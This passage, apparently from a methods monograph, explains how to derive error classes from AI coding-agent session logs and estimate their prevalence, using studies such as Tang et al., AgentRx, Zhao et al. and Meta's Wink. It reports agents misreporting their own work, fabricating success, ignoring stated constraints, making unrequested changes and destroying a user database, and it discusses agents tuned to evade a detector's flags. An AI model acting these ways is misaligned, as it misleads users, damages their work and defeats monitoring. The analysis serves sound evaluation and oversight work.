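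The logs then need a common format, and long ones usually need shortening to fit into a model's context. Tang and colleagues kept every user message in full but cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving 500 to 5,000 characters depending on the length of the session. To check the effect of the cuts, they reprocessed 30 sessions without them. Of the distinct problems found in either version, 81.8% were found in both. Some of the difference may come from variation in the model's output, but the cuts could also have changed which problems the model found.

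The number of errors depends on the unit counted. If an agent runs its tests from the wrong directory 12 times before the user points this out, that can count as one faulty session, one *episode* (a single breakdown, from the request to the user's correction) or 12 faulty steps. Episodes are usually a good compromise. Whole sessions are too coarse for finding error classes, since a long one can contain several unrelated mistakes. Steps show where to intervene but count the same mistake repeatedly. Claims are the best unit for studying what the agent believed, but a session can contain hundreds of them.

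### From free notes to a codebook

A useful note describes an event concretely, for example "added a validate method that the loader never calls". A note like "poor reasoning" only gives an opinion about the event, so nobody can regroup it later. Jarmak suggests sorting the notes into roughly five to ten themes and choosing themes that need different investigations. A theme called "reasoning failure" would combine bad plans, badly executed plans and misread results, so nobody could tell from a high count what to repair.

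Each theme then needs rules for borderline cases. An invented codebook entry for the flipt error might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class | New code that nothing calls |
| Definition | The agent adds a function because it believes that existing code will call it, and no existing code does |
| Include | A validation method below the level that the loader checks, or an event handler that the agent never registered |
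| Exclude | A helper function that the agent meant to call itself, or a function that the user requested for later use |
| Evidence | The patch, the place in the base commit where the call would have to happen, and the agent's statement that it would |

The exclusions matter as much as the definition. When two careful people keep labeling the same cases differently, Jarmak treats the disagreement as evidence about the codebook. The definition may be vague, or depend on something the log doesn't record. The team should revise the rule and keep the original labels so anyone can see what changed.

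Jarmak cites practitioners' untested recommendation to read at least 100 sessions. A common rule is to stop at *saturation*, when new records add no new error classes. This rule works only for fairly common classes. A random sample of 100 records has a 95% chance of including an error that occurs in 3% of records, but less than a 10% chance of including one that occurs in 0.1%.

For *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 failed runs, about 22 minutes each. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would take nearly 3,700 hours. A model can label the remaining sessions once the team has compared its labels with people's on sessions not used to write the codebook. If the team later changes an error class's definition, it has to repeat the comparison for that class.

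### Grouping summaries by similarity

A team can also have a model summarise every session and let software group the summaries. An *embedding* model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups similar lists, and a model names each group. This takes little human time.

The result depends on what the summaries describe. If the prompt asks for a summary of the session, the groups will mostly reflect topics, such as databases or login pages. Asking for the earliest mistake produces groups that are closer to error classes, but similar wording can still mislead. Consider three summaries:

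- "The agent added a validate method to the Redis settings, but nothing calls it."
- "The agent wrote a helper function for spreadsheet formulas, but nothing calls it."
- "Incoming payments have no effect because the agent expected the framework to find its new handler automatically."

The Redis error has more in common with the invented payments error than with the spreadsheet error, although the Redis and spreadsheet summaries look most alike. In both the Redis and payments cases, the agent wrongly assumed that existing code would find what it had added. The spreadsheet case comes from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a set of investment-banking tasks. The agent was supposed to build a spreadsheet that recalculates when a banker changes an input. It wrote a function for inserting formulas but never used it, and filled the sheet with fixed numbers.

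| | Free notes and a codebook | Clusters of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Finds well | Errors that only someone who knows the code would recognise | Common patterns across far more sessions than people can read |
| Tends to miss | Rare errors outside the sample | Errors that the summary omits, and small groups that the algorithm absorbs into larger ones |
| Splits wrongly | One error that annotators explain in different ways | One error that occurs in different technologies |
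| Merges wrongly | Different errors under a vague name | Different errors in similar words |

The two methods work well together. Lau and colleagues had a model describe the earliest clear mistake in each failed run of an agent based on GPT-5.4. People helped group the descriptions into classes, with rules for what each class includes and excludes, and a model then assigned each description to a class. The four classes were faulty code and formulas (41%), reasoning and logic (27%), giving up on retrieving data (18%) and made-up figures (13%).

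Those classes are still broad. "Reasoning and logic" includes both adding cost savings to revenue and valuing loss-making companies by a multiple of their earnings. An instruction that prevents one of these errors would not prevent the other, so a team would have to divide the class before trying to reduce the errors in it.

### A study of 20,574 real sessions

Tang and colleagues applied most of this procedure to 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. About 72% of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had saved with a tool called SpecStory and published, and the rest came from SWE-chat. The researchers looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer objected.

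GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may not make sense without an instruction in the third. For each episode, it wrote a description and quoted the supporting messages. This produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong even though the prompt required evidence. The researchers read 100 records and found two kinds of false positive.

In one kind of mistake, the model judged the agent by its own idea of good behaviour. It might criticise the agent for not asking permission, even though the developer never complained. In the other, the model drew conclusions from what was missing from the log. For example, some exports leave out tool calls, so an agent that edited a file can look as if it only promised to.

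A second pass by GPT-5.4 checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118 (53.9%). Of the rejected records, 42.3% involved the model's own expectations and 57.7% missing information. The most common single reason, at 35.7%, was that the agent's action might have happened outside the visible log. Teams with complete logs should see fewer rejections for this reason.

The second prompt's detailed exclusion rules, which described eight kinds of invalid record, screened out many false positives. When the researchers removed these rules in a test, the share of records accepted rose from 56.2% to 74.0%. They checked 30 of the newly accepted records, and 27 were false positives.

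Two experts then reviewed 200 of the final records and judged 93% to be real episodes (95% confidence interval 89–96%). To check for missed episodes, annotators rated the process's coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that it had found every valid episode. The average was 1.77. A session could get a 1 whether the process had missed one episode or several, so this average doesn't translate to a recall of 88.5%.

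#### Three rounds of codebook revision

Two researchers independently wrote free notes on 100 of the final records and combined their notes into a first codebook. GPT-5.4 used this codebook to label all the records provisionally. The researchers then read ten records from each class to look for classes to split, merge or redefine, paying special attention to the catch-all class "other". In the second round, they clarified four classes. In the third, they merged "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction" because it covered only 0.11% of records and overlapped with the larger class. They found no need for further changes.

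Two researchers tested the final labels by independently labelling 100 records and then settling their disagreements. The table shows how often they agreed beforehand and how often the model matched their final answer.

| Label | Agreement between people | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom: what the agent did wrong | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cause: why it happened | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Severity of the damage | 0.71 | 0.64 |
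| Whether the log shows a resolution | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The quoted messages usually show the symptom but often not the cause, because the same wrong edit can come from a forgotten instruction, an unread file or an ambiguous request. The model labelled 26.9% of causes "cannot determine" and another 36.5% "instruction-following failure", defined in the codebook as ignoring a clear instruction for no identifiable reason. These two labels explain little about the cause, and they cover about 63% of episodes.

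Severity depends on what happened to the project, which a conversation may not reveal. The study's finding that 90.5% of episodes cost the developer only effort or trust is therefore less reliable than it looks. If the model used that label equally often in the test sample, about 90 of the 100 records would have had it. The model made 36 errors on severity, so at least 26 of those labels would have been wrong. The correct severity may have been higher or lower.

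#### Seven symptoms and a blind spot

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a stated constraint | 38.33% | Keeps asking for confirmation after the developer said not to |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 26.95% | Builds infinite scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Reports its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Says that all ten parts of a task are complete, when a missing database column makes the feature fail |
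| Implements the right thing wrongly | 17.82% | Adds a test with the wrong expected year |
| Misdiagnoses the project | 11.56% | Blames an outdated configuration for build errors and says that the files named in them don't exist |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changes a slide's format when asked why it looks the way it does |
| Runs a malformed command | 2.87% | Uses Bash syntax in PowerShell |

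The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label. They are shares of episodes, not sessions, so 11.56% doesn't mean agents misdiagnosed the project in one session out of nine.

The study counts only errors that a developer objected to in the conversation. It records no episode if a developer quietly fixes a bug in the editor or nobody notices it. It would probably miss the flipt patch, because the agent's new method looked fine and the user had no reason to complain. Developers also tend to protest when an agent ignores an instruction but may fix a small coding error themselves, so the ranking partly reflects what developers complain about.

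The mix also varied with the interface. Constraint violations made up 49.5% of episodes with command-line agents and 32.3% with agents inside a code editor, while faulty implementations made up 8.5% of command-line episodes and 22.9% of editor episodes. The tools and tasks differed too, so the interface may not explain the difference.

Episodes became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. A class's share can grow even when its count falls. For example, if episodes fall from 100 to 60 and inaccurate reports fall from 20 to 15, the reports' share rises from 20% to 25%.

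### Tracing several symptoms to one fault

One early mistake can cause a string of later ones. Jarmak describes a run in which the agent makes a wrong plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test from the wrong directory and misinterprets the failure. If the wrong plan caused the other three mistakes, fixing the plan matters most. Counting all four equally would hide this and give long runs too much weight.

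Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents browse the web and work with files. They first noted every failure, including those from which the agents recovered. They then classified only the *critical step*, the earliest failure from which the run never recovered.

Under this rule, the error to blame may not be the first one. In one run, the annotators of an earlier dataset had blamed a step, but the system recovered from it by switching to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path.

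Jarmak suggests testing a suspected cause with a counterfactual. The reviewer keeps everything before the suspected step unchanged, imagines that the agent got that step right, and asks whether the same failure could still have followed in the same way. If it could, the step is probably a symptom, or the log doesn't contain enough to decide. If the log is insufficient, "unresolved" is a better label than a guess.

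In their study of failed command-line runs, Zhao and colleagues recorded three moments instead of one:

- the *decisive error*, which determined the eventual failure
- *lock-in*, after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign of trouble

Half of the failed runs had reached lock-in by about step 12, between the typical times of the decisive error and the first visible sign. In the median run, lock-in came just one step after the decisive error, but 239 of the 1,184 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

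In one run, the user asked for a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. The agent tried to create it with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It created the folder elsewhere, then set and checked the access rules there. A reviewer who labels only the symptom would record that the agent ignored the requested location and miss the decisive error, a false assumption about permissions, which suggests a different fix.

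Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors into nine types in three groups. In 57.9% of runs, the agent misused or failed to check information that was available. In 32.8%, it lacked the knowledge or ability to do the task, and in 9.4%, the environment blocked it or the error fit no other type. The first group was the largest for all 21 combinations of model and agent framework, although its share ranged from 44% to 80%.

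The two annotators agreed closely, but both had seen the same draft labels from a model, which could have led them to the same mistakes. They also knew how each run ended. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of a run, along with the task's requirements, it recognised 28.8% of the cases that had already passed lock-in. An error class that people can recognise afterwards may therefore be hard to detect while the agent is working.

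A false report of success may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. In the same data, agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, but 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. An agent trained to report honestly would not give its user a false sense of security, but it would usually still fail the task. A codebook can use separate labels for symptoms and causes, so that it records inaccurate reports without counting them as the reason for the failure.

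Barke and colleagues also built a tool, AgentRx, to find the critical step automatically. It derives rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy and the events so far, then lists each violation with its evidence. A model uses this list to choose the critical step and its class. In one run, an agent acting as a shop assistant said that 11 T-shirt options were available, but AgentRx counted a different number in the response from the agent's tool.

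AgentRx was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating the critical step, but this is a relative gain. On a benchmark of multi-agent logs that Jarmak describes, the best method tested at the time found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases. Automatic tracing is therefore better for suggesting steps for a person to examine than for determining the final cause.

### Why a borrowed taxonomy can miss the main failures

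Several published taxonomies could save a team the work of building its own. MAST, for example, has 14 types of failure, derived from 1,642 runs of five multi-agent frameworks and grouped into system design, coordination and verification. A team with a single coding agent would have little use for the types about coordination between agents, and might need more detailed types for errors in reading code.

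A fixed list of error classes produces a complete-looking chart even when its classes don't fit the errors. A labeller puts each error into the nearest class, so an unfamiliar error gets counted under a broad one. Jarmak reports that an early taxonomy for one of the monograph's own projects omitted the failures that turned out to dominate, and that a later version based on the project's logs separated them. The published files don't include the labels, so nobody else can check the counts.

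Even when the classes fit, their shares may not carry over. Barke and colleagues applied the same nine classes to four groups of runs, and three of the classes show how much the results varied:

| Class at the critical step | Retail assistant | Cloud incident response | Web and file tasks | Mixed tasks from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request lacked information | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
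| Safety or access rules blocked the agent | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Agent misinterpreted a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |

A team that based its priorities on the retail results would work on clarifying requests, which caused none of the failures in the web tasks.

A catch-all class with a short free-text description makes it possible to record errors that fit no other class. Tang and colleagues' prompt told the model to use their catch-all freely, but only 0.34% of episodes fell into it in the final labels. The nine AgentRx classes include no catch-all, so errors that fit them poorly would be harder to notice. A published taxonomy is most useful after the team has read its own logs, as a list of errors to look for again.

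### Sessions that people may not read

Open coding requires access to the logs, which privacy rules may forbid. A model can instead read the sessions and answer fixed questions about them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes such an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Models classified each session by the kind of work, the user's expertise and the outcome. One classifier rated the evidence that something had gone wrong, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a user's complaint.

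Anthropic compared some of these labels with automatic usage records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code contained code changes. That is good evidence for this label, but usage records can't confirm that an agent misunderstood a project. The analysis also used categories set in advance, so it wouldn't by itself reveal an unexpected kind of mistake.

A team could write its codebook from sessions whose users agreed to let people read them, then have a model apply it to the private sessions and return only counts. But the volunteers' sessions may differ from the rest. Tang and colleagues note that their public logs overrepresent early adopters and leave out private projects.

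Labels for the type of work also help explain changes in how often each error class appears. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing documents became more common. Wrong diagnoses could have become rarer over the same period because people asked for fewer diagnoses, even if the agent hadn't improved.

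### Testing whether a class is real

Even an error class with a clear name and many examples can be an artefact of the prompt or of one reader's theory. Three tests can detect this.

**Independent labelling.** Two people who didn't invent the class receive only the codebook and a set of new sessions, including some without the error. If they can't pick out the same cases, the definition isn't ready. Simple agreement can mislead when a class is rare. If two people each flag a random 5% of sessions, they will still agree on about 90.5% of them, mostly because neither flags anything. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

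```
kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
        / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

If the two people agree on 95% of the sessions, kappa is only about 0.47. Tang and colleagues reported simple agreement because kappa can be low for unbalanced classes even when people mostly agree. Barke and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.89, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable. For a rare class, it also helps to report how many of the cases flagged by at least one person were flagged by both.

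To test the error classes on held-out sessions, the team freezes the codebook and applies it to the repositories it set aside. Barke and colleagues similarly used classes they had already fixed to label 45 runs from other datasets. But they measured annotator agreement on 30 runs from the three original systems, so the high kappa doesn't show that the classes were equally clear in the 45 new runs.

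A stronger test is whether the class predicts something outside its own definition. If "new code that nothing calls" is a real class, tests that call the new function directly should usually pass in those sessions, while tests that run the whole program should fail. Recurrence is another useful sign. In the study by Tang and colleagues, once any of the seven symptoms had appeared in a repository, it was more likely than average to appear in that repository's next session with a problem. Malformed commands were about four times as likely as average to reappear. That may reflect the developer's computer more than the agent, since an agent that uses Bash syntax in PowerShell will hit the same error each time.

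If the cases in an error class share a cause, a fix aimed at that cause should remove most of them and leave unrelated classes alone. For the flipt error, a team could tell the agent to find the code that will call a new function before writing the function, then run the same tasks with and without the instruction. If only some of the cases disappear, the class may include both cases where the agent didn't read the code and cases where it misread it, and the team can use the logs to separate them. If nothing changes, the instruction may have been too weak, so a failed fix is poor evidence against the class. A successful fix is better evidence for it, provided the drop in errors is larger than the normal variation between runs.

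## Estimating how common an error class is and whether a fix reduced it

To find out whether a fix reduced an error class, a team needs to know how common the class was before and after. The easiest figure to get is the share of sessions that the detector flags. That isn't the error rate, because some flags are wrong and the detector misses some errors. People have to audit a random sample of the flagged sessions and another of the unflagged ones. The estimate is then:

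```
error rate = flagged share × precision
           + unflagged share × share of unflagged sessions with the error
```

Suppose a detector for "new code that nothing calls" flags 1,200 of 20,000 sessions, and people audit 600.

| | Sessions | Audited | Audited sessions with the error | Estimated total with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 900 |
| Unflagged | 18,800 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 188 |
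| All | 20,000 | 600 | | 1,088 |

The estimated error rate is 5.4%, and recall is 900 out of 1,088, or about 83%. The flagged share of 6% is close to the error rate only because the 300 false alarms roughly offset the 188 misses. With a weaker detector, the flagged share can be far from the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that judged a company's transaction agents with a recall of about 20%. In one case it flagged nothing, which, with recall that low, was almost no evidence that errors were rare.

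Auditors shouldn't know which sessions the detector flagged, since that could sway them. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a model to label 19,405 publications, and the human reviewer saw the source text but not the model's labels or reasons.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The two audits are independent, so their variances add up:

```
variance = 0.06² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 200  +  0.94² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 400
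```

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.5 percentage points, giving an approximate 95% interval of 4.5% to 6.4%. The unflagged audit contributes 87% of the variance because each error found there represents 47 sessions, compared with 6 in the flagged audit. Reading all 1,200 flagged sessions would narrow the margin of error only from ±0.98 to ±0.92 points. Reading 200 more unflagged sessions would narrow it to ±0.83.

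A team can narrow the margin further by auditing only sessions where the error is possible. If only 5,000 of the unflagged sessions added a new function, the others can't contain this error, so drawing all 400 audits from those 5,000 would cut the margin to about ±0.6 points.

Four errors are too few for the normal approximation behind this interval. For the unflagged audit alone, the approximation gives a lower bound of 0.02% on the miss rate, or about five sessions among all 18,800, even though the auditors found four in a sample of 400. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) studied the same two-sample design for searches of legal documents and found that normal intervals often did not contain the true recall. He recommends simulating the plausible number of cases in each group instead. In this example, the simulation gives an error rate of about 4.7% to 6.8% and a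 recall of roughly 67% to 93%.

Small audits also tend to overstate recall. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. Estimates based on samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged documents average 31%. If the unflagged sample contains no relevant documents, the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

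### When the audit finds no errors

If auditors find no case in *n* sessions, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this *rule of three* for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 sessions, the rule gives 1% and the exact formula gives 0.99%.

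If the audit of 400 unflagged sessions had found no errors, the miss rate could still have been 0.75%. That would mean 141 missed sessions and a recall of 86% rather than 100%.

The rule assumes that the sessions are independent, but sessions from the same user or repository often share the same mistakes. A common adjustment replaces *n* with an effective number of audits:

```
effective audits = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
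```

Here *m* is the number of audits per repository, and *r* is the correlation between sessions in the same repository. With no cases in 400 audits from 40 repositories, the upper bound is 0.75% if *r* is 0, 4.1% if *r* is 0.5 and 7.5% if *r* is 1. You can't estimate *r* from audits that found no cases. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had the same problem with repeated treatments of the same children and reported bounds for all three values of *r*. Auditing one session from each of 400 repositories largely avoids the problem.

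When the audit does find cases, a *cluster bootstrap* can account for the correlation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to analyse comments on 82 scientific papers. A program drew 82 whole papers at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result, repeating both steps 10,000 times. A team can resample whole repositories in the same way.

### Choosing a correction

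Two other corrections are common in work on language models as judges. The first comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. It uses *sensitivity*, another name for recall, and *specificity*, the share of error-free sessions that the detector leaves unflagged:

```
error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, starts from the flagged share in all sessions and corrects it by the average error in a random audit:

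```
error rate = flagged share
           + share of audited sessions with a missed error
           − share of audited sessions with a false alarm
```

With the weighted audit from the example, both formulas give 5.4% again. They differ when a team applies an old audit to new sessions. Suppose the error rate halves to 2.7% and the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The detector now flags about 759 of 20,000 sessions, and its precision falls from 75% to 59% because there are fewer real cases but about as many false alarms.

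| Method, using the old audit | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Old precision and miss rate | 3.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.7% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also found in simulations that only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased when the true rate changed. This estimate also lets a team measure sensitivity on a collection with extra known errors, which helps when an error class is rare. But the known errors may be easier to detect than other errors in the class.

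The Rogan–Gladen formula is unreliable when the detector is little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero and small mistakes in the inputs produce large errors in the estimate. The estimate can also be negative when the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes.

Prediction-powered inference is a better choice than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the audit is a fresh random sample of the same sessions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that it is more precise in that case if the sample is large. It also works for measures that aren't yes or no, such as the average number of wasted steps. With a poor detector it can do worse than the audit alone, so *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much weight the detector's output gets. The Rogan–Gladen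 correction is useful when the audit is older or deliberately oversamples errors, provided the detector's accuracy hasn't changed.

### Comparing two periods

That condition often fails when a team compares two versions of an agent. A fix may remove the obvious cases and leave the subtle ones, which lowers the detector's sensitivity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a shared audit reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judging model was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared audit put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Separate audits removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The adjusted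 form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

A team can avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps:

1. Keep the detector fixed, including its model version, its prompt and the way the logs are shortened. When Tang and colleagues repeated their search for agents' mistakes on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.4, the number of valid episodes rose from 340 to 362. A team that switched models between periods could mistake that for a 6% increase in errors.
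2. Run the fixed detector again on the old logs instead of relying on the flags stored at the time.
3. Audit new random samples from both periods, mixed together so that auditors don't know which period a session comes from.
4. Compare the same kinds of task, or weight both periods to the same mix. Otherwise the rate can change even if the agent doesn't, as in the comparison of Qwen3.8's claims with its predecessor's.

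Tang and colleagues checked their trends this way by separating code-editor sessions from command-line sessions. Constraint violations grew significantly as a share of episodes in both groups. Inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant on its own, so the changing mix of session types may explain part of the overall trend.

Even a careful comparison can detect only fairly large changes. If each period's estimate has a margin of error of ±1 percentage point, the difference between them has a margin of about ±1.4 points, so a fall from 5.4% to 4.4% could be due to chance.

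Testing many error classes at once produces false discoveries. If a team tests 40 classes for a change at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, it can expect two apparent changes on average. Teams commonly limit these errors with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The team sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 × 1/40, the second with 0.10 × 2/40, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is below its limit and accepts that change and all those earlier in the list. On average, at most about 10% of the accepted changes will be false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. A simpler precaution is to confirm a surprising change on new sessions before acting on it.

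None of these steps rules out other causes, such as new users or a change in the build system. A controlled comparison rules them out by randomly assigning work to the old or the new version during the same weeks. Assigning whole repositories is better than assigning single sessions, because code from one session affects later sessions in the same repository.

### Turning an error class into a standing check

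Once a team understands an error class, it can add a check that runs on all future work. The flipt error, a `validate` method that nothing calls, could become any of these:

| Check | Flipt example | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Load a configuration with an invalid Redis setting and expect an error | Behaviour with a known right answer | Covers only the cases someone wrote |
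| Linter rule | Report every settings section whose `validate` method the loader can't reach | Patterns visible in the source code | Flags valid exceptions |
| Written instruction | "Find the code that will call a new method before you write it" | Habits that lead to many different defects | The agent may ignore it |
| Review criterion | "Does existing code call each new method that depends on it?" | Questions that need judgment | The reviewer may be wrong |
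| Correction during the run | Remind the agent when it adds such a method without opening the loader | Mistakes that waste many later steps | A false alarm can derail good work |

A test or linter rule is usually the best choice when the team can state the error exactly, because it gives the same answer every time and the agent can't overlook it. If the error takes too many forms for a rule, the team can use a review criterion. Written instructions are easy to add but unreliable on their own. Agents often violate constraints that users have stated, and in the RepoNorm experiment they broke many norms they had been given. An instruction therefore works best alongside a check that catches the errors it doesn't prevent.

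Correcting an agent during a run makes sense when waiting until the end would waste work or cause damage. Advice is enough if the agent is rereading the same file, but some actions must be blocked. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer wanted to add passwordless login. The agent changed the user database's settings in a way that destroyed existing users' data, then proposed changes that would have deleted the database again. A rule that blocks such deletions until a person approves them doesn't depend on the agent following advice.

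### Wink, a system that corrects agents while they work

In *Wink* (2026), Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta describe a correction system they built from the company's production sessions. They read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with "Dislike" and derived the classes in the table below. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for these classes in almost 43,000 randomly sampled sessions.

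| Class | Typical behaviour | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | Collects code by hand although the user named a review tool | 15.95% |
| Tool call failure | Keeps calling a tool with invalid arguments | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | Edits files unrelated to the task | 6.62% |
| Infinite loop | Repeats the same action without progress | 5.21% |
| Any of these | | 29.2% |

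Nanda and colleagues call the last column prevalence, but it is the share of sessions their classifiers flagged. They required a precision of at least 80% and reported no recall. If 80% of the flagged sessions were real cases, those would make up 23.4% of all sessions, compared with the 29.2% flagged. At that precision, the true rate would exceed 29.2% only if the classifiers missed errors in more than about 8% of the unflagged sessions, and nobody measured how many they missed.

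While the agent works, a separate observer model reads its trajectory at fixed intervals. If the observer detects one of the classes, Wink inserts a message, hidden from the user, that describes the problem and suggests what to do. The agent doesn't wait for the observer, so the advice sometimes arrives late.

The main result comes from 10,554 sessions in which Wink intervened. Another model read the 15 steps after each intervention and judged whether the agent had stopped the misbehaviour and made progress. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one intervention and 79.1% of those with several. In a sample of failed recoveries, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice (37%).

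These rates probably overstate what Wink achieved. In a manual check of tens of sessions, 85.7% of the recoveries identified by the judge were real. If that holds for the sessions with one intervention, their true recovery rate is between 78% and 87%, depending on how many recoveries the judge missed. Sessions in which the first advice worked are also more likely to be in the one-intervention group, because no second intervention was needed. There was also no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues saw agents recover before late advice arrived, so some would have recovered without Wink.

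For comparison, a "shadow" test had the observer look for misbehaviour but give no advice in a random subset of sessions. It flagged 18.6% of 3,864 checks in those sessions and 15.1% of 4,168 checks in sessions with advice. The reported p-value of 0.00003 was calculated as if every check were independent, although there were more than five per session. With a correlation of 0.5 between checks in the same session, it would be about 0.02. The observer that triggered the advice also measured the result, so an agent that only became harder to flag would appear to have improved.

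The live experiment is stronger evidence because its measures don't depend on the observer. For 15 days, Meta split its production traffic evenly between agents with and without Wink.

| Measure | Relative change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
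| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

These gains are far smaller than a 90% recovery rate suggests. Wink intervenes in only some sessions, and it changes the outcome only when the agent wouldn't have recovered by itself. The experiment also didn't measure whether the final patches were correct, so fewer interventions by engineers could mean that the agents needed less help or that the engineers noticed fewer mistakes.

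### When the detector becomes a target

Tang and colleagues suggest that the errors found in session logs could guide the training of new models. But a detector becomes a less useful measure once a team trains or tunes an agent to avoid its flags. The number of flags can fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because it makes mistakes that the detector misses. For example, if an agent added a `validate` method to flipt that only a test calls, a detector that flags functions without callers would miss it, and flipt would still accept invalid settings.

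Suppose a team tunes its agent's instructions until the detector flags 300 of 20,000 sessions instead of 1,200. Precision is still 75%, but the share of unflagged sessions with the error has risen from 1% to 3%. That makes 225 correctly flagged cases and 591 missed ones, or 816 in total, down from 1,088. Flags have fallen by 75%, but errors by only 25%. Auditing only the flagged sessions wouldn't reveal that the detector now misses more errors.

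A team should therefore keep some audits separate from all tuning. People label a random sample that includes unflagged sessions, and the team keeps those labels out of the detector's examples, the agent's instructions and any training data. Those who tune the agent see only the overall rate, because seeing individual cases would let them tune the agent to the audit. Even the overall rate becomes a target if the team tests many versions on the same sample and keeps the one that scores best, so the final comparison needs new sessions that played no part in that choice.

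## The Claude Code quality reports of early 2026

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. She wrote that the agent had been getting worse since February and that her team could no longer trust it with complex engineering. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, her evidence was an analysis of session logs by Ben Vanik, who works with her on the compiler project IREE. On 23 April, Anthropic confirmed that three of its changes had made Claude Code worse. The case therefore lets readers compare measures from users' logs with a company's account of what went wrong.

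### What the users measured

Vanik (benvanik on GitHub) published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models whose quality was in question, wrote the text.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
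|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The first measure is the number of file reads divided by the number of edits. The second is based on whether the agent's recent tool calls before each edit include a read of the same file, but Vanik doesn't say how far back this check goes. The third is the number of log entries created when a user presses Escape to stop the agent.

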